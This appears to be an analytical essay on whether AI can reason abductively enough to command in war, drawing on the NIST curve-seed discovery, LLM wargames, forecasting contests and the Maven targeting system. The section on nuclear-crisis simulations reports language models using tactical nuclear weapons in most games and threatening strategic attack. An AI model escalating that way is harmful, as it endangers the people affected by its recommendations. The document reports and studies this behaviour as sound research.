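Humans are often poor at abductive inference too. In early October 1973 Egypt massed troops and bridging equipment along the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence took this for an exercise, because its analysts were convinced that Egypt would not fight until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel. Egypt attacked on 6 October. The analysts had considered the right explanation but had given it far too low a prior probability.

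### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 a machine-learning system found an explanation, which people had missed for years, for the origin of some numbers used in ECDSA, a method of signing digital messages that protects much of the web. ECDSA uses mathematical objects called elliptic curves. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves, each with a "seed", an apparently arbitrary number that helps to fix the curve's shape. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds came from the National Security Agency without explanation, and people had long wondered about their origin.

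The favoured theory was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had put a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", through a hash function. A hash function scrambles any text into a number. Solinas had forgotten the wording, and he died in 2023. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda repeated the theory that year when he announced a bounty for the answer.

An employee of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the joke sentence and that Claude solved the problem in under 30 minutes. The NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, rather than a sentence.

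Such a generator always produces the same output from the same starting number. Computers of that kind count time in whole seconds, so 1997 and 1998 together give only about 63 million starting points. According to Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the generator produced one byte at a time, and the NSA's program tried each sequence of 20 bytes as a seed, rejecting it if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Valsorda wrote a new program that confirmed this. It is still unexplained why the procedure yields about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA supplied.

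This fits Peirce's schema closely. The seeds were puzzling, but they would be a matter of course if someone had generated them from the clock. The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that no machine learning system can come up with an explanation missing from its users' list, because Claude is such a system and the people known to be searching had been looking for something else. The idea was not exotic, since programmers have often started random number generators from the clock, but many good military guesses also look obvious once someone has made them. It may have helped that the question did not steer Claude towards the joke sentence. Staff officers know this effect well and sometimes withhold a commander's theory from the analysts who have to test it.

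### Answers nobody can check

Hunter and Bowen's defenders can reasonably reply that Claude could test its hypothesis by checking whether it reproduced the published seeds, and a wrong guess wasted only a little computing time. But a commander who guesses that a bridge is a feint may have to move a division before finding out, and the enemy can change plans in the meantime.

There is wider evidence that this difference matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for right answers only where a program can recognise them, which is rarely possible in war.

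In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) makes the same distinction within a headquarters. He borrows the terms "puzzles" for problems that have a right answer and "mysteries" for those that don't. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, so someone can check the system's answer and retrain it if the answer was wrong. Predicting what the enemy will do is a mystery, and even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck. Pfaff argues that commanders facing mysteries must often reason by abduction, and that they should judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it adapts.

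Pfaff overstates the contrast when he says that in such cases there may be no truth to find. The enemy building the bridge usually intends something, even if he has not told anyone. Pfaff also disagrees with Hunter and Bowen about the machine's role. He expects AI to generate candidate explanations for people to interpret and challenge, but if Hunter and Bowen are right, AI should be unable to generate them. In his longer study, *Fighting with Data* (2026), he likewise treats machine-made explanations as something commanders must learn when to trust.

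The reply from checking is stronger than the argument from logic. It rests on a shortage of feedback, which better simulations or records might reduce, rather than on the form of inference. It also applies to people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that experts can trust their intuition only if they have learned it in a fairly regular environment with good feedback, and few generals have fought enough wars to meet that condition. But generals have spent their lives reading other people's intentions, which may help them more than solving any number of puzzles.

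### Searle, Bishop and understanding

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine presents a broader philosophical objection to AI from J. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who argued in 2021 that computation can never produce understanding. Bishop relies partly on John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The rules are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules, doesn't understand what it processes either.

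This objection applies to every computer program, including logic programs for abduction and any future general AI, whereas Hunter and Bowen object only to machine learning. Even if a machine proposed the right explanation for the bridge, Bishop would deny that it knew what a bridge was.

The room in Searle's argument, however, gives excellent answers. If a machine gave a commander equally good advice about the enemy, its lack of understanding would not make the advice worse. Bishop adds that without understanding AI will always be prone to "egregious" mistakes and will never transfer knowledge smoothly from one field to another. Those claims are about performance and need separate evidence. The essay offers some, including the defeat of KataGo and a DARPA system for detecting people that failed to spot marines who approached it under cardboard boxes. These failures show that those systems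 were unreliable, but people who understand the world also fall for disguises.

The essay takes no side on Bishop's argument and notes that philosophers remain deeply divided over Searle's. Its concern is long-term planning. The German navy's objectives for "2035 and beyond", for example, call for AI in surface and underwater warfare, and such plans assume that engineers will eventually fix today's failures.

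## Replies about AI's place in command, and the evidence from wargames and war

Nobody appears to have published a formal reply to Hunter and Bowen, in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* or elsewhere. The two have restated their case in a Faculti video interview, *Artificial Intelligence, command decisions, and kitsch visions of war* (2024), and on the podcast Angry Planet. A few writers on military AI have adopted it. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) use Hunter and Bowen's definition of abduction but credit it to *Neocentaur*, where Wilcox and William Barry had quoted it from Hunter and Bowen a year earlier.

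The main opposing views come from people working on the wider question of how armies should divide command between humans and machines. Some wrote before Hunter and Bowen, and those who wrote later had their own purposes.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Hunter and Bowen cite a rival account, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), in eight of their notes. It treats machine learning as a technology that makes statistical prediction cheaper. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Prediction is used with good data and clear judgment about what to predict and how to act on the answer. Both are often scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that an army relying on AI will need its people more.

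Suppose a supply officer has to choose between two roads. A program uses records of past convoys to estimate the risk of ambush at 10 per cent on the short road and 2 per cent on the long one, which takes six hours longer. The long road is the better choice only if the delay would do less than 8 per cent as much harm as an ambush. The program supplies that figure, but the officer still has to decide how bad it would be for the ammunition to arrive late, and how much risk to the drivers that justifies.

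This division of labour gives AI a larger role than Hunter and Bowen can accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI would be more useful in war if the data were better, whereas the abstract of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* denies that "more data or more computing power" would solve the problem. If Hunter and Bowen's premises are right, the 10 per cent figure is already a problem, because it describes the road as it used to be. If the road has been unusually quiet for a week, the enemy may have left or may be preparing a larger ambush, and the officer has to choose an explanation before she knows whether the old convoys are any guide.

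Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that explaining the quiet is part of judgment, which they already leave to people. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether the prediction is useful. Goldfarb and Lindsay have the better case on that point, because an officer who knows how often ambushes normally happen is more likely to notice that a quiet week is strange.

Relying on human judgment is also risky. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), an earlier version of the argument, calls human judgment both "an organizational strength" and "a strategic liability" in its subtitle. The more an army depends on a few people's judgment, the more its enemy gains by confusing them.

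### Institutions and the boundary problem

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that good data and clear judgment come from institutions, such as shared technical standards, quality control and settled ways of making decisions. A ride-sharing company can automate its routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, but it still relies on drivers to handle crowded streets. Wars, by contrast, are rare, and the enemy has an incentive to corrupt the data.

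Lindsay revives the objections that David Parnas, a computer scientist, raised to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Parnas resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the plan's software. He argued that military software became reliable only because people fixed it while it was in use. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

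Parnas was discussing hand-written programs, but the difficulty of rehearsing a war applies equally to systems that learn. Lindsay's point about data has weakened somewhat since 2023, because language models learn mostly from text that nobody wrote for military use.

If AI depends on institutions, as Lindsay argues, it should do well in an air campaign against a country that intelligence agencies have watched for years, and badly in the first week of an invasion nobody expected. Hunter and Bowen's logic gives no reason to expect this difference. Lindsay still worries that AI could bring unmanageable administrative complexity and prolong limited conflicts whose victims get little attention.

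Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, starts from Boyd's loop and also concludes that greater dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. But he doubts that armies can keep the machine's work separate from the human's. In his CSIS essay he warns that it will be hard to contain the strategic effects of AI-supported tactical decisions. A program might recommend jamming a radar to protect a few aircraft without taking into account that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. This is a problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay, and for Payne's "firebreak" between operations and strategy.

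### Planning with language models

Gerras and Hill (2025), of the US Army War College, argue that the era of human intuition is ending and that military AI is poised to make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders. Most advocates of AI in planning claim less and want it to help the staff.

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A team from Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, built a language model called Hermes for an exercise in deterring a rival without fighting. The team loaded it with open-source intelligence, academic work on deterrence, and military doctrine, including the adversary's. Students asked it about elections, Chinese infrastructure projects and how the adversary used its diesel submarines. They also used it to generate hypotheses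 about where and when they might gain an advantage, which is close to what Hunter and Bowen say machine learning cannot do.

The trial shows that officers found Hermes useful, but not that it improved their plans. Jensen and Tadross call the trial "only illustrative" and report no comparison with students who worked without Hermes. Tadross managed Scale AI's defence accounts.

COA-GPT (short for "course of action"), an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory, drafts the plan itself. As Gallitelli (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the staff describe the mission in words and images, a language model supplied with military doctrine proposes a plan, and the commander asks for changes. Once the commander approves the plan, the program runs it in a simulation built on the video game StarCraft II and scores the result. It awards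 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain, deducts 10 for a friendly unit that is lost or retreats, and counts the casualties on each side. The system can draft a plan in seconds and offer dozens of alternatives, whereas a human staff usually has time for two or three.

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, compares this scoring to the body counts of Vietnam. He cites a survey in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. The scoring can mislead in the same way. A plan that destroys five enemy units and loses two of its own would score 30, while a plan that bypasses the enemy and seizes a bridge without loss would score 10, even if taking the bridge would decide the campaign.

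Gallitelli also objects that the simulation contains no friction, because the program has the location of every unit. The program gives each unit one order at the start and cannot revise it, and friendly casualties were higher than with methods that kept updating their orders.

He suggests several repairs, including a technique called a partially observable Markov decision process. In it, a program assigns a probability to each situation it might be in, updates the probabilities as reports arrive, and chooses the order with the best expected result. This would make the simulation more like war, but someone still has to list the possible situations, so the technique has the same gap as the staff officer's calculation about the bridge in daylight.

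Gallitelli shares Hunter and Bowen's view of the technology, calling AI "the final frontier of inductive reasoning", but he wants armies to improve COA-GPT and use it under a human commander. Most of the faults he finds are in the simulator and the scoring, which engineers can work on without settling what kind of inference a language model performs.

### Two exercises and a NATO wargame

Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence comes from two exercises in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was part of a course for theatre army staff, and the organisers initially discouraged one team from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed only thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost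 the game because of the mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment.

In the second exercise, trainee army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. The lead facilitator pointed out the omission at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf present this as a failure of abduction, the kind of reasoning they say is needed for problems without precedent.

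That interpretation is hard to accept. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in relations between China and the United States, so a system that merely repeated common patterns in its training text should have mentioned it. The students also missed it, though they can presumably reason by abduction.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal" and do not say how many people took part. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is far behind the models of late 2026. The lesson of the first exercise is less dated because it is about people. A more accurate model might even make automation bias worse, since its users would get out of the habit of checking its output.

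NATO tested language models more systematically in November 2025, in a wargame called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the models first played an entire game without people, producing a coherent story but making critical procedural errors. They then assisted human players, and taught the rules well but carried them out inaccurately. When the organisers put the rules into a structured format and repeated the test, the models followed them much better.

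The centre published these results without figures, so the size of the errors and the improvement is unclear. Still, the pattern is not what one would expect from Hunter and Bowen's argument. The models failed at applying rules to cases, a form of deduction that conventional computer programs do very reliably. They did better at maintaining a plausible account of an unfolding war, although such an account can be wrong.

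### Models in nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* set three leading models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Before acting, each model had to reflect on its situation and forecast what would happen next. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that across 21 match-ups, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Payne called the results "sobering".

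Panda and Reddie praise the design but deny that such games are wargames. A wargame puts people in a difficult situation to find out how they reason, and the discussion afterwards is often as valuable as the moves. A game between models shows how models behave but very little about how a human government would. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's figures as a forecast of nuclear war, but they are still relevant to whether an AI could command, because that question concerns the model's own behaviour.

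Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. If this is right, the models were repeating patterns in their training text, which fits Hunter and Bowen's picture of an inductive machine. But Panda and Reddie offer this explanation tentatively, and Payne suggests instead that training on human feedback produced the escalation. We also can't tell from the percentages whether human players in the same crises would have been more restrained.

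### Prediction without command

Forecasting contests test the narrower claim that machines can predict. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

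Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect prediction to become easier in this way. The result complicates Hunter and Bowen's argument. If forecasting world events requires abduction, the bots either perform it or do equally well without it. If forecasting does not require it, machines could do much of the work of intelligence staffs.

Forecasting is only part of command. Metaculus gives the bots a precise question, whereas a commander has to work out which question matters, often while an enemy tries to make her ask the wrong one. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data will often be missing, secret or deliberately corrupted, and leaders will still misread or politicise the intelligence they receive.

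### Maven and the strike on Minab

The US military's best-known AI system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in drone footage and now helps staffs find and choose targets. Pfaff cites a 2024 study of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using AI did targeting work that had taken far more people during the Iraq War. Gallitelli says it had taken 2,000. Pfaff attributes the smaller staff to speed and to a new division of labour, in which the machine sorts data and flags anomalies and people interpret them.

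The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause of that strike is in dispute. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

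If outdated intelligence was the cause, Minab is poor evidence for Hunter and Bowen's argument, because a human officer using the same intelligence could have made the same mistake. It would better support Goldfarb and Lindsay, who expect bad data to undermine AI in war.

Maven's successes do not refute Hunter and Bowen either. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* draws on a framework that separates data analysis, decision support and autonomous execution. A system that proposes targets for an officer to approve is decision support. Command includes the authority to approve those targets and to decide what the campaign is for and when to stop it.

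The distinction is clear in theory, but in practice it depends on what the officer does. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That does not prove that anyone hurried, because many people work at once and they may have vetted some targets long before. But an officer who approves a target because a machine marked it as acceptable exercises authority without much judgment, and nobody outside the US government knows how often that happened in Iran.
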